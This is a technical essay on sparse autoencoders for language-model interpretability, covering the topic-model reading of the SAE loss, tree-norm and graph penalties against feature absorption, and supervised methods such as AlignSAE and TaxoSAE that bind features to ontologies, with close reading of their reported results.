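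If directions don't vary, only the total strength $S_k$ of each topic matters. With many small contributions, $S_k$ follows a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$ and rate $\beta$. Because the topics are independent, the overall strength $s = \sum_k S_k$ follows a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$, and the shares $S_k/s$ follow a Dirichlet distribution centred on $\boldsymbol{\theta}$. For large $\kappa$ the shares are close to $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ itself, so Girrbach and Akata replace one with the other and write $\mathbf{z} = s\boldsymbol{\theta}$. The embedding is then

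$$\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}, \qquad \mathbf{z} \geq 0$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions. This is an SAE decoder, with topics as features and topic strengths as activations.

To find the most probable $s$ and $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ for a given embedding, they minimise the negative logarithm of the posterior probability:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert \mathbf{x} - W\mathbf{z} \rVert_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k + \text{const}$$

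Setting $\kappa = 1$ and every $\alpha_k = 1$ removes both logarithms. The activations are non-negative and add up to $s$, so $\beta s$ equals $\beta\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$. The result is reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the loss of an ordinary SAE with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$.

The last steps don't sit well together, because replacing the shares with $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ requires a large $\kappa$ and removing the logarithm requires $\kappa = 1$. There is a shorter route to the same loss. Suppose each activation independently follows an exponential distribution with rate $\beta$. The prior is then

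$$p(\mathbf{z}) = \prod_k \beta e^{-\beta z_k}$$

and its negative logarithm is $\beta\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1$ plus a constant. In the topic model this corresponds to setting $\kappa$ to the number of topics, which is large, and looking for the most probable $\mathbf{z}$ directly. So the conclusion survives, and the product makes it plain what an L1 penalty assumes about features: they have nothing to do with each other.

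Girrbach and Akata extend the argument to TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. Their prior treats all codes with exactly $k$ active features as equally good. Finding the best set of $k$ features would require searching every combination, so the encoder approximates it in a single pass. They still assume that topics are independent.

### What a structured prior would replace

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, read SAE training on language-model activations in the same way, with the reconstruction error as a likelihood and the penalty as a prior. This works for any penalty $\Omega$, which corresponds to the prior

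$$p(\mathbf{z}) \propto e^{-\lambda\Omega(\mathbf{z})}$$

If $\Omega$ is a sum with one term per feature, the prior is a product with one factor per feature, so the features are independent. A penalty that ties the corgi feature to the dog feature can't be written as such a sum. It replaces the assumption of independent topics without changing the rest of the derivation. Girrbach and Akata note that some hierarchical SAEs already relax this assumption, and they leave the matching hierarchical topic model to future work.

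The SAE loss also treats successive tokens as independent, although Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. An ontology would not help with this, because it links concepts, not positions in a text.

The continuous topic model still differs from the SAE setting in two ways. It describes one embedding per document, whereas most SAEs for language models work on one activation vector per token. "A mixture of themes" describes a newspaper article more naturally than it describes a language model's state at the word "short", where one of the features concerns spelling.

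The more important gap is the continuous topic model's lack of word distributions, which Girrbach and Akata point out. Each $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ is a direction in the embedding space, not a weighted list of words. Graph-Sparse LDA brings in its ontology through $P$, the matrix that turns concept-words into observed words, and the SAE has no such matrix. Graph-Sparse LDA also never links one topic to another. Anyone using an ontology with an SAE therefore has to attach it somewhere new. The candidates are the activations, the decoder vectors, and a set of word distributions fitted to the features afterwards.

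### A tree norm on the activations

The most direct change is to replace the L1 penalty with the tree norm of Jenatton and colleagues, a weighted sum over groups that each contain a node and its descendants. Each group can contribute either its largest value or its Euclidean length. With Euclidean length and all weights equal to 1, the penalty is 2 when only corgi is active, at strength 1, and rises to $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.414$ when dog is also active at strength 1.

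Jenatton and colleagues tested this norm by learning dictionaries for small patches of photographs and using them to fill in missing pixels. When 90% of the pixels were missing, the mean squared error (multiplied by 100) was 65.9 with a tree and 72.1 with a flat dictionary of the same size. When 50% were missing, the errors were much closer, at 18.6 and 19.3. They also arranged 13 topics from 1,714 machine-learning papers in a tree. The root topic contained very common words, and topics further down covered subfields such as neuroscience and optimization. When they used such topics to sort newsgroup postings into two categories, the tree and the flat dictionary performed about equally well. They based their claim that the tree was more interpretable on inspection.

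Using the norm in an SAE raises two problems. First, Jenatton and colleagues warn that forcing activations to be non-negative, as ReLU does, can set extra entries to zero and so break the rule that an active child has active ancestors. The norm would therefore encourage the rule in an SAE without guaranteeing it. Second, their efficient algorithm requires any two groups to be either nested or separate, which MeSH violates because a heading can have several places in the hierarchy. Gradient descent could still minimise the sum, but a concept with two parents would belong to more groups and be penalised more for no good reason.

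### What the tree norm does to absorption

An example shows why the choice of penalty matters. Let $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ be orthogonal unit vectors, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the direction for "dog" and $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. On a text about a corgi, the activation vector is $\mathbf{p} + \mathbf{d}$.

An SAE could rebuild this vector with two separate features, each active at strength 1, or with one merged feature with direction $(\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{d})/\sqrt{2}$, active at strength $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ keeps the merged direction at length 1. Without that constraint, the SAE could lower its penalty by making decoder vectors longer. Both reconstructions are perfect, so their losses differ only in the penalty.

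The L1 penalty is 2 with separate features and 1.414 with the merged feature. After merging, the dog feature still activates on other dogs but not on corgis, which is absorption. If a fifth of the dog texts were about corgis and the rest mentioned no breed, the average penalty would be 1.2 with separate features and 1.083 with absorption. TopK also encourages merging, because it frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

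The corgi feature can also take on only part of the dog direction. If it takes on 30%, it points along $\mathbf{d} + 0.3\mathbf{p}$, and the dog feature is active at 0.7 instead of 1. The table gives the loss for each arrangement on a corgi text, with all weights equal to 1.

| Features for "corgi" | L1 | Tree norm, Euclidean | Tree norm, largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and offset, separate | 2 | 2.414 | 2 |
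| 30% absorbed | 1.744 | 2.301 | 2.088 |
| Merged, placed under dog | 1.414 | 2.828 | 2.828 |
| Merged, placed outside the tree | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

The tree norm reverses the preference for fully merged features over separate ones. A merged feature under dog belongs to both the dog group and the corgi group, so its strength counts twice in the penalty, and leaving the dog feature inactive does not reduce it.

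The Euclidean version still favors partial absorption. When both features are active at 1, slightly reducing the dog feature lowers the penalty at a rate of 0.707, while the corgi feature's strength hardly rises at first. The penalty is lowest when about 31% of the dog direction is absorbed, which resembles the gradual absorption that Grandien and colleagues describe. If the norm is the largest value instead, the dog feature adds nothing to the penalty as long as it is no stronger than its child, and even slight absorption raises the total. That version of the tree norm is probably the better one to adapt to SAEs, at least if absorption is the main concern.

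The bottom row is harder to deal with. If the merged feature sits outside the tree, or at the top of some other tree, it belongs only to its own group. Its penalty is again 1.414, and absorption is penalised less than separate features under every penalty in the table. An SAE for a general language model needs such places because many of its features, such as those for "the" in different contexts, have no node in WordNet. One remedy is to penalise features outside the tree more heavily. In the Euclidean example, the extra weight would have to exceed 1.71 to give the separate features the lower penalty, but it would also apply to every legitimate feature that the ontology doesn't cover.

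### A penalty on distances between decoder vectors

Instead of acting on activations, the ontology could act on the directions. If $E$ is the set of links in the ontology, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the decoder vector of feature $i$ and $c_{ij}$ the weight of a link, the added penalty is

$$R = \sum_{(i,j) \in E} c_{ij}\, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \mathbf{d}_j \rVert_2^2$$

This graph Laplacian penalty pulls the decoder vectors of linked concepts together. It is named after the matrix that encodes the links when the sum is written in matrix form.

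Word vectors provide the precedent. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, took vectors that other methods had already learned from text and adjusted them so that words with a link in a resource such as WordNet became more similar. The adjusted vectors did substantially better on standard tests of word meaning in several languages. *Introducing Inter-Relatedness between Wikipedia Articles in Explicit Semantic Analysis* (2020) writes out the objective, in which $\hat{\mathbf{q}}_i$ is a word's original vector and $\mathbf{q}_i$ the new one:

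$$\sum_i \Big( \alpha_i \lVert \mathbf{q}_i - \hat{\mathbf{q}}_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} \beta_{ij} \lVert \mathbf{q}_i - \mathbf{q}_j \rVert^2 \Big)$$

The first term keeps each vector near its original position. With equal weights and a single neighbour, each update moves a word's vector to the midpoint between its original position and its neighbour's current one. In an SAE, the reconstruction error would have to replace the first term, because the penalty alone would be smallest if all linked features were identical.

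This penalty is counterproductive for absorption. The squared distance between the dog direction $\mathbf{p}$ and the separate offset $\mathbf{d}$ is 2, but between $\mathbf{p}$ and the merged direction it is only 0.586, because the merged direction already contains some of "dog". The Laplacian and L1 penalties therefore both favour the merged feature. The Laplacian penalty might still help a reader find related features through the similarity of their decoder vectors, but a dog feature that fails to fire on corgis would still fail to fire on them.

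The same formula can act on activations, with $(z_i - z_j)^2$ in place of the distance between decoder vectors. On a corgi text, the penalty is 0 if separate dog and corgi features are both active at strength 1, and 2 if a merged corgi feature is active while the dog feature above it is inactive, so this version discourages absorption. But it also penalizes some correct behaviour, because the squared difference is symmetric, while every corgi is a dog but not every dog is a corgi. On a greyhound text, the dog feature should be active and the corgi feature inactive, yet the link between them adds 1 to the penalty.

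Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Organized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, derive the activation version from a Gaussian prior and test it on GPT-2. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that here predicts one layer's activations from another's, and a graph that linked similar sentences. With the graph penalty in place of L1, the crosscoder explained slightly less of the variance (93.5%, compared with 94.0%). The measurements hardly support their conclusion that the penalty aligned the features with the graph. Among the 64 nearest neighbours, 1.34% were correct with the graph penalty and 1.29% without it, and among the nearest 256 the version without it did slightly better.

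A graph penalty can do much better when the graph is right. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) study SAEs for image models, where the usual loss treats neighbouring patches as unrelated. They split each patch's activations into a part that should vary smoothly across the image and a part for local detail, and derive a Laplacian penalty on both from an explicit prior. On artificial data with known concepts, the new SAEs recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On a real image model, their features also covered objects more completely, but the SAEs reconstructed fine detail somewhat less accurately.

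This shows that replacing an independence assumption can be worthwhile, but the graph is a grid of patches, where each patch has a known position and objects extend across neighbouring patches. Features have no such positions in an ontology. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues avoid needing positions by smoothing decoder vectors over a graph of neurons that tend to be active together.

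### Factorising word distributions after training

The approach closest to Graph-Sparse LDA leaves the SAE unchanged and applies the ontology to descriptions of its features. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, although both parts exist separately.

Girrbach and Akata supply the missing word distributions. After training an SAE they freeze it and learn a matrix $B$ in which $B_{kw}$ is the probability of word $w$ given feature $k$. (Graph-Sparse LDA uses the letter $B$ for something else, the mixture of topics in each document.) They choose $B$ to make the words of each document as probable as possible under

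$$p(w \mid \mathbf{x}) = \pi\, p_0(w) + (1-\pi) \sum_k \theta_k B_{kw}$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the share of feature $k$ in the document's total activation. The term $p_0$, with $\pi$ set to 0.3, accounts for words that are common everywhere, so that features don't have to. The method also gives more weight to words that occur in few documents. The main tests used SAEs with 3,072 features and a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The resulting topics did well on automated tests of coherence, but a row of $B$ is still a long list of words with no stated relation to each other, like a topic in LIDA.

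The ontology can shorten the list in the same way as before. Replace $B$ with a product:

$$B_{kw} \approx \sum_c A_{kc} P_{cw}, \qquad P_{cw} = 0 \text{ unless } w \text{ is } c, \text{ an ancestor of } c \text{ or a descendant of } c$$

Each row of $A$ describes one feature in a few concept-words, and the features share $P$. Substituting $AP$ into Girrbach and Akata's formula gives Graph-Sparse LDA's formula for word probabilities, except for the background term and the mixture, which comes from the frozen SAE. Doshi-Velez and colleagues used a similar factorisation to give their sampler a good starting point. They fitted an ordinary topic matrix, then split it into $A$ and $P$ by improving each in turn under the ontology's constraints.

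An L1 penalty on $A$ would have no effect, because each row consists of probabilities that add up to 1 and so always has an L1 norm of 1. Limiting the number of concept-words per feature would work, as would the sparse prior that Graph-Sparse LDA uses.

This method changes only the descriptions, so it can't repair a feature. For example, a dog feature that is inactive on corgis will stay inactive on them, even if $P$ has a row for the concept-word "dog" that suits most features.

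| | dog | greyhound | poodle | corgi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words for the feature (row of $B$) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Words implied by the label "dog" (row of $P$) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.20 |

A reader who sees only the label "dog" will wrongly expect the feature to be active on corgis. The description is now shorter and easier to read, but less faithful. The last row does show this problem, though, since the largest discrepancy is at "corgi". Publishing each label with its worst-fitting words would warn readers about such errors, which neither a flat word list nor a bare label does.

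Another difficulty is that some features aren't about subject matter. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that embeddings also encode sentiment, style and document length. A feature for long documents would still get a row in $B$, because some words appear more often in long documents than in short ones. The factorisation would then assign the feature whatever concepts best covered those words.

### Deciding which feature belongs to which node

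Both the tree norm and the Laplacian penalty require someone to specify which feature is "dog" and which is "corgi". Faruqui and colleagues adjusted vectors that already belonged to known words, but the features of an untrained SAE are random directions, and any of them could end up responding to any concept.

If we give the SAE a tree in the shape of WordNet and let training fill it in, we make no use of WordNet's facts about concepts, such as that corgis are dogs. When the features have no names, a penalty based on the real ontology is identical to one based on a shuffled ontology, because both depend only on the tree's shape. Any benefit would come from having a hierarchy at all. Jenatton and colleagues rely on training to fill in the tree when they write that learned dictionary elements will "self-organize" to match the prior, but they specified only how many children each node has, and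 no node stood for a particular concept.

Someone could instead train a flat SAE, label its features, match the labels to the ontology and then train again with the penalty. This is somewhat circular, since the ontology is supposed to make features readable but the method needs readable features to start with. Mistakes would also do damage. For example, if a feature for hot dogs were placed under "dog", the tree norm would add little penalty for the dog feature being active on recipes. Labelled training texts would avoid the circularity by fixing each feature's concept in advance, but only for concepts that someone has labelled.

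Assigning features to parents can be difficult even when the hierarchy has no names. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in parent–child pairs and moves children to other parents during training, because a fixed tree can leave children under parents that are never active. It also requires parent and child to reconstruct the child's concept together, because activity alone is weak evidence of a hierarchy, as *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) also mentions. A feature that is active on every token satisfies the activity rule for a parent of every other feature, whatever it represents.

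Factorising word distributions largely avoids this problem, because it matches words to nodes and words already have names. The remaining problem is choosing between the meanings of a word such as "leaf".

### Replacing the parent or keeping it active

In Graph-Sparse LDA, a general term can replace specific ones, which shortens the topic. The tree norm instead lengthens the list of active features, because an active corgi feature should come with an active dog feature. "DiGeorge Syndrome" has three ancestors, so it would need four active features. The large text SAE that Girrbach and Akata trained has 32 active features per embedding on average, so this one concept would take up an eighth of them.

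Replacement works in Graph-Sparse LDA because $P$ restores the detail. An SAE decoder has only one fixed direction per feature. If the dog feature replaced the corgi feature, the decoder would reconstruct every breed the same way, and the differences between breeds would become reconstruction error.

*HiPACE* (2026) works out when an SAE would accept that error. In its model, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a residual of size $\alpha$, and the penalty is $\lambda$ for every active feature. If $k$ children are present, representing them separately costs $\lambda k$. A single parent feature costs $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper only when

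$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two children and $\alpha = 0.5$, the parent is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 0.5. With only one child present, the parent is not the better choice at any penalty. An SAE might therefore use the general feature alone for a text about several breeds, but not for a text about one corgi. In Graph-Sparse LDA, by contrast, a topic can gather its narrow terms from thousands of different records, so the general term can be worthwhile even if no patient has more than one kind of epilepsy.

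## The case for binding features to a given ontology

People who want to bind features to an ontology point out that the vocabulary already exists. Experts in medicine, law and finance have spent years settling which concepts matter and how they relate, and someone auditing a model in one of these fields usually knows beforehand what to look for. It seems wasteful to train an SAE without that knowledge and then search thousands of unnamed features for the one that represents "lymphocyte". Instead, researchers can reserve a feature for each concept and train it on labelled examples. They then know from the labels which feature stands for which concept and don't have to match them up afterwards.

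*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE training with language model training. Pre-training on raw text gives a language model broad abilities, and post-training then shapes them to what people want. By this analogy, ordinary SAE training includes only the pre-training stage, and binding features to an ontology adds the post-training.

An ontology also records how concepts are related, which a flat SAE does not. *TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a T cell is a kind of lymphocyte, and a lymphocyte is a kind of immune cell. In a flat SAE, the T cell feature may be active while the lymphocyte feature is not. A flat list also doesn't show how large an edit is. Replacing "T cell" with "B cell" leaves the cell a lymphocyte, while replacing it with "neuron" changes its higher categories too.

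### Slots beside a free bank

AlignSAE reads the activation vector at one layer of a frozen language model, at the last token of a question. Its features consist of one slot for each concept and a much larger bank of free features for everything else. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the concepts are relations such as "birth city" and "employer".

Training starts with 100 rounds through the data as an ordinary SAE. Another 500 rounds then use a longer loss:

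$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\perp} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ turns the slot activations into probabilities with the softmax function and penalises the SAE if the labelled concept gets a low one.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$ penalises correlation between the slots and the free features, so that the free bank does not carry the same concept.
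- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ trains a small extra network to predict the answer from the slot, which encourages the slot to carry information that bears on the answer.

Suppose the slots for birth city, university and employer have activations of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the question is about a birth city, the alignment loss is $-\ln 0.84 = 0.17$. If it is about a university, the loss is 2.17, and training will raise the university slot's activation relative to the others.

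This loss only trains the right slot to score higher than the others. It has no option for "none of these", and it doesn't determine what the slots should do on text about other topics. A slot with a clear name may therefore be readable on the questions it was trained for but unpredictable elsewhere.

### Reading a relation and changing it

For the simpler of their two main tests, Yang and colleagues invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, 124-million-parameter model, to memorise these facts. Then they trained AlignSAE with six slots and 10,000 free features on two phrasings of each question, and held out two others.

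At layer 6, about halfway through the model, the correct slot was the most active on every test question with familiar wording and on 91.2% of those with new wording. At layer 0, it was the most active on only 23.8% of the questions with familiar wording, not far above the 16.7% expected by chance.

To test whether the slots affect the model's answers, the researchers ran swaps in which they added a different slot's decoder vector, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation vector and let GPT-2 continue. For example, boosting the university slot on a question about a birth date changed the answer from "24, March, 1964" to "Wesleyan University". A swap counts as successful only if the model gives the correct fact about the same person. At layer 6, the success rate was 54% at $\alpha = 1$, 85% at $\alpha = 2$ and 23% at $\alpha = 10$.

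The abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but the detailed results give 84.7%. The lower figure is better supported because the error analysis lists 154 failures in 1,000 test examples. In about three quarters of those failures, the model still gave the right type of answer, such as the wrong city after a swap to "birth city".

Good binding does not guarantee good control, or vice versa. When Yang and colleagues removed $\mathcal{L}_{\perp}$, the correct slot was still the most active on 68.9% of newly worded questions, but only 4.6% of swaps succeeded, probably because the free features still carried the old relation. Removing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ reduced binding to about chance, yet 72% of swaps succeeded at a very high strength.

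The gap was wider in the harder test, which used questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The model had to name the mentor and then the classmate. With 20 relations, AlignSAE picked the correct slot 100% of the time at both steps, but only 7.86% of swaps succeeded at its best setting. With a standard SAE, between 1.5% and 2.7% succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second answer depends on information spread across all the earlier tokens, so an edit at one token and one layer can't change it. The question also names both relations, so a slot could activate on the word "classmate" without contributing much to how the model finds the classmate.

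A larger trial used 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of real-world facts. The correct slot was the most active on 98.7% of training questions and 75.7% of questions with new wording or new people, compared with about 1.1% by chance. Binding evidently works for many more than six concepts, although it did noticeably worse on two relations that had only four and six examples.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that supervision creates the match between slots and concepts, and that this match need not reflect how the model itself arranges the concepts. Their results show that a linear reading of the activations can recover the relation and that, in the simple case, changing it changes the answer. These results are useful, but weaker than finding that GPT-2 has a single "employer" feature of its own.

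### Supervision without a hierarchy

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) independently arrived at a similar idea in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*. Their guided SAE (G-SAE) ties features to labelled concepts during training. They tested it on toxic language, writing style and private information, which are closer to practical uses than invented biographies. They report better detection and finer control with less damage to the text.

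Härle and colleagues also propose a score for how well a single feature captures a concept. It starts from the accuracy of that feature alone, and one of its terms falls if adding more features improves accuracy. If one feature detects toxicity 80% of the time and adding three more, one at a time, gives 85%, 90% and 95%, the average gain over the single feature is 10 points and the term is 0.9. This is a reasonable way to detect a concept that has split across several features, because a reader who knows only the best feature would miss the rest.

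*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* goes further and fixes by hand which entries of the sparse code can be nonzero. Each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", has a block of 10 numbers. The block is zero for every prompt that lacks the concept and takes the same learned values for every prompt that contains it. Training learns these values along with a decoder that uses them to rebuild the prompt's embedding in Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. The method has no L1 penalty, since the labels already determine which entries are zero, and it needs no encoder.

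Training on about 1,500 prompts let the researchers replace dark hair with blond hair by swapping blocks, even in combinations that the training prompts never contained. They inspected more than 50 such images and found the right hair colour in all of them, though other parts of the picture sometimes changed. The version without an encoder is suited to editing, but readers can't use it to identify which concepts are present in an unlabelled embedding.

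None of these methods uses an ontology's links between concepts. They need a list of concepts and labelled examples, and would work the same way if "dog" and "corgi" were unrelated.

### One SAE for each level

Guo and colleagues try to build in the links with TaxoSAE, a stack of SAEs with one for each level of a taxonomy and the most specific concepts at the bottom. The bottom SAE takes the language model's activation vector as input, and each SAE above it takes the reconstruction from the SAE below. Information about a cow therefore passes through the "cow" level before it reaches "mammal" and then "vertebrate".

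Every SAE has three kinds of entry. Taxonomic slots stand for the concepts at that SAE's level of the ontology. Complement slots stand for what a question asks about a concept, such as "typical lifespan" in "How many years does a cow typically live?" The remaining 10,000 entries are unassigned.

The training questions carry labels only for the bottom level and the complement. To obtain a target for the next level, TaxoSAE turns the taxonomic slots into probabilities $p^{(k)}$ and adds up the probabilities of each parent's children:

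$$p^{(k)} = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{taxo}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \tilde{u}^{(k+1)} = \arg\max_j \big[A^{(k)} p^{(k)}\big]_j$$

The matrix $A^{(k)}$ has a 1 wherever concept $j$ is the parent of a concept on level $k$, and 0 elsewhere. The parent whose children have the largest total probability becomes the target $\tilde{u}^{(k+1)}$. If the bottom level gives cow 0.35, bat 0.20 and eagle 0.45, then eagle is the most probable animal, but the target on the next level is mammal, because cow and bat add up to 0.55.

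The full loss adds the following terms at every level $k$, where $h^{(k)}$ is the reconstruction and $h^{(k-1)}$ the input.

| Term | Formula | Purpose | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE loss | $\lVert h^{(k)} - h^{(k-1)} \rVert^2 / \lVert h^{(k-1)} \rVert^2 + 10^{-3} \lVert z^{(k)} \rVert_1$ | Accurate, sparse reconstruction | 1 |
| Taxonomic alignment | $\text{CE}(z_{\text{taxo}}^{(k)}, \tilde{u}^{(k)})$ | The target concept's slot is the most active | 1 at the bottom, 5 above |
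| Complement alignment | $\text{CE}(z_{\text{comp}}^{(k)}, c)$ | The same for "typical lifespan" | 1 |
| Taxonomic–complement separation | $\lVert \text{corr}(z_{\text{taxo}}^{(k)}, z_{\text{comp}}^{(k)}) \rVert_F^2$ | "Lifespan" stays out of the cow slot | 0.5 |
| Taxonomic–free separation | $\lVert \text{cov}(z_{\text{taxo}}^{(k)}, z_{\text{free}}^{(k)}) \rVert_F^2$ | "Cow" stays out of the free entries | 0.01 |
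| Value | $\text{BCE}(\text{Val}_k(z^{(k)}, c), \text{answers})$ | The slots predict the right answers | 1 |

CE is the cross-entropy from the softmax example, with $\tilde{u}^{(1)}$ as the human label and $c$ as the labelled complement. The network $\text{Val}_k$ combines a taxonomic slot with a complement slot to predict the right answers. BCE scores each candidate answer separately, because a general concept can have several right answers. For "mammal" and "lifespan", the right answers are the lifespans of all the mammals at the bottom level.

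Guo and colleagues say the alignment term teaches the rule that a parent is active whenever its child is. In practice it is close to ordinary labelling, because if the bottom SAE correctly identifies a cow, the target one level up is "mammal", which can be read from the taxonomy.

### Two small taxonomies

Both of Guo and colleagues' datasets have three levels, with 18 concepts at the bottom and 6 in the middle. The Bio taxonomy consists of relations. "Father", for instance, belongs under "immediate family", which belongs under "social relations", one of three top concepts. The 18 bottom relations come from Freebase, a public database of facts, but the researchers created the upper levels themselves. The Animal taxonomy consists of some of ConceptNet's "is a kind of" links, and its top concepts are "vertebrate" and "invertebrate".

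GPT-2 was fine-tuned on the 360 facts in each dataset, such as a cow's lifespan, and on questions about the taxonomy, such as "Is a cow a mammal?" (159 for Bio and 1,126 for Animal). The model had therefore just learned the same hierarchy that the SAEs would look for. This makes for a clean test of the method, but the results don't show how readily it would work on a model that had learned its taxonomy from ordinary text.

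The most informative baseline uses labels only after training. Guo and colleagues train a stack of unsupervised SAEs and, for each concept, pick the feature whose average activation on that concept's questions most exceeds its average on any other concept's. The table compares these features with TaxoSAE's slots. "Readout" is the percentage of questions on which the right slot or feature is clearly the most active.

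| Measure | Bio, selected | Bio, TaxoSAE | Animal, selected | Animal, TaxoSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout of "cow" from a cow question | 77.9 | 100.0 | 60.7 | 84.3 |
| Readout of "mammal" from a cow question | 82.1 | 100.0 | 53.1 | 86.9 |
| Readout of "mammal" from a mammal question | 61.4 | 69.8 | 22.5 | 47.9 |
| Readout of "vertebrate" from a mammal question | 60.7 | 92.0 | 64.7 | 86.6 |
| Readout of "vertebrate" from a vertebrate question | 63.7 | 87.8 | 43.2 | 50.6 |
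| Units used per middle-level concept | 298.0 | 1.5 | 415.6 | 1.7 |
| Successful swaps, bottom level (%) | 81.8 | 84.7 | 40.5 | 43.6 |
| Successful swaps, middle level (%) | 12.2 | 41.8 | 25.5 | 27.6 |

The row names use animals as examples, and the Bio columns report the same measures for relations.

TaxoSAE's advantage in readout is large, especially on questions about general concepts, which its training did not include. The exception is at the top of the Animal taxonomy, where the right slot wins 50.6% of the time on questions about vertebrates or invertebrates as such, which is chance for two concepts. The "vertebrate" slot is usually active on questions about cows and mammals but doesn't reliably identify questions about vertebrates themselves, so its name would mislead a reader who relied on it.

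The number of units measures how concentrated a concept's activation is. A concept whose activation is spread evenly over four units scores 4, and one that uses a single unit scores 1. TaxoSAE scores close to 1, but its loss rewards concentration, so the score mostly confirms that training worked.

The swap results are more mixed. At the bottom level, features selected after training do nearly as well as slots. At the middle level, TaxoSAE has a clear lead on Bio, but its lead on Animal is only 2.1 points, less than the standard deviation of 2.4 across repeated training runs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also suggests that labelling features after training can work fairly well. It used labelled datasets to identify features in ordinary SAEs and found that they steered a model much better than an earlier evaluation had reported, though still not as well as prompting on the steering benchmark AxBench.

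Slots have a stronger advantage in selectivity. When Guo and colleagues switched off a concept's slot, the model's accuracy on that concept's questions fell to between 0% and 2%, while accuracy on other questions stayed between 91% and 100%. Switching off a selected feature at the middle level reduced accuracy on the other questions much more, to 43% for Animal and 60% for Bio.

Guo and colleagues repeated the Bio experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model about four times the size of GPT-2 small. Readout was similar, and switching off slots was again very selective. Swaps were weaker than in GPT-2 small, at 60.5% for the bottom level and 13.7% for the middle, but still above the 44.1% and 4.3% for selected features. These figures come from the middle layer, which they did not tune. In later layers, TaxoSAE reached 76.2% and 36.5%.

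### Placing a beetle among the insects

A taxonomy should also help with concepts that have no slot. Guo and colleagues tested the Animal model on 24 further animals, such as pigs, beetles and newts. Accuracy in choosing the right class was 63.9% at the middle level and 76.1% at the top level, compared with 26.0% and 56.8% for selected features and 16.7% and 50% for chance. On 24 new relations in Bio, such as "uncle", TaxoSAE's middle-level accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 75.9% for selected features.

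This is probably the best evidence that the upper slots respond to something general. The labelled questions did not mention beetles, so the model presumably drew on what GPT-2 had learned about them before fine-tuning. But accuracy on individual animals varied widely around the average. The model placed 12 of the 24 animals correctly at least 99% of the time, and most of the errors involved a few animals, including sparrows, owls, goldfish and ants. A person using the "bird" slot would have had trouble predicting that it often fails on sparrows.

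### What the hierarchy adds to the labels

TaxoSAE uses both labels and links, so its lead over unsupervised SAEs does not show which of them helped. Guo and colleagues removed one loss at a time to see what each contributed. Without taxonomic alignment, bottom-level readout on Bio fell from 100% to 0%, and swaps fell from 84.7% to 1.3% at the bottom and from 41.8% to 2.2% in the middle. These results are about as bad as those from assigning features to concepts at random.

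This is weaker evidence for the hierarchy than it seems, because the alignment term also contains the labels for the bottom level. Without that term, nothing in training pushes the SAE to put "father" in the father slot rather than in any other. To isolate the effect of the links, one would need to keep the bottom labels and change only the parents, for example by shuffling the ontology. Guo and colleagues did not run this control.

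The comparison with a flat AlignSAE is more informative because this baseline has the same information as TaxoSAE but no stack. It is a single SAE with a slot for every concept at all three levels, and it receives the correct label for each level.

| Bio | Flat AlignSAE | TaxoSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Readout, middle level from middle-level questions | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Readout, top level from middle-level questions | 89.0 | 92.0 |
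| Readout, top level from top-level questions | 91.7 | 87.8 |
| Successful swaps, bottom level | 5.5 | 84.7 |
| Middle level matches after a bottom-level swap | 0 | 100 |
| Successful swaps, middle level | 18.3 | 41.8 |

Labels alone are enough for reading concepts, that is, for telling a person what a feature responds to. In this experiment, each method is ahead on some measures and the differences are small, so the results give no reason to prefer the stack for this purpose.

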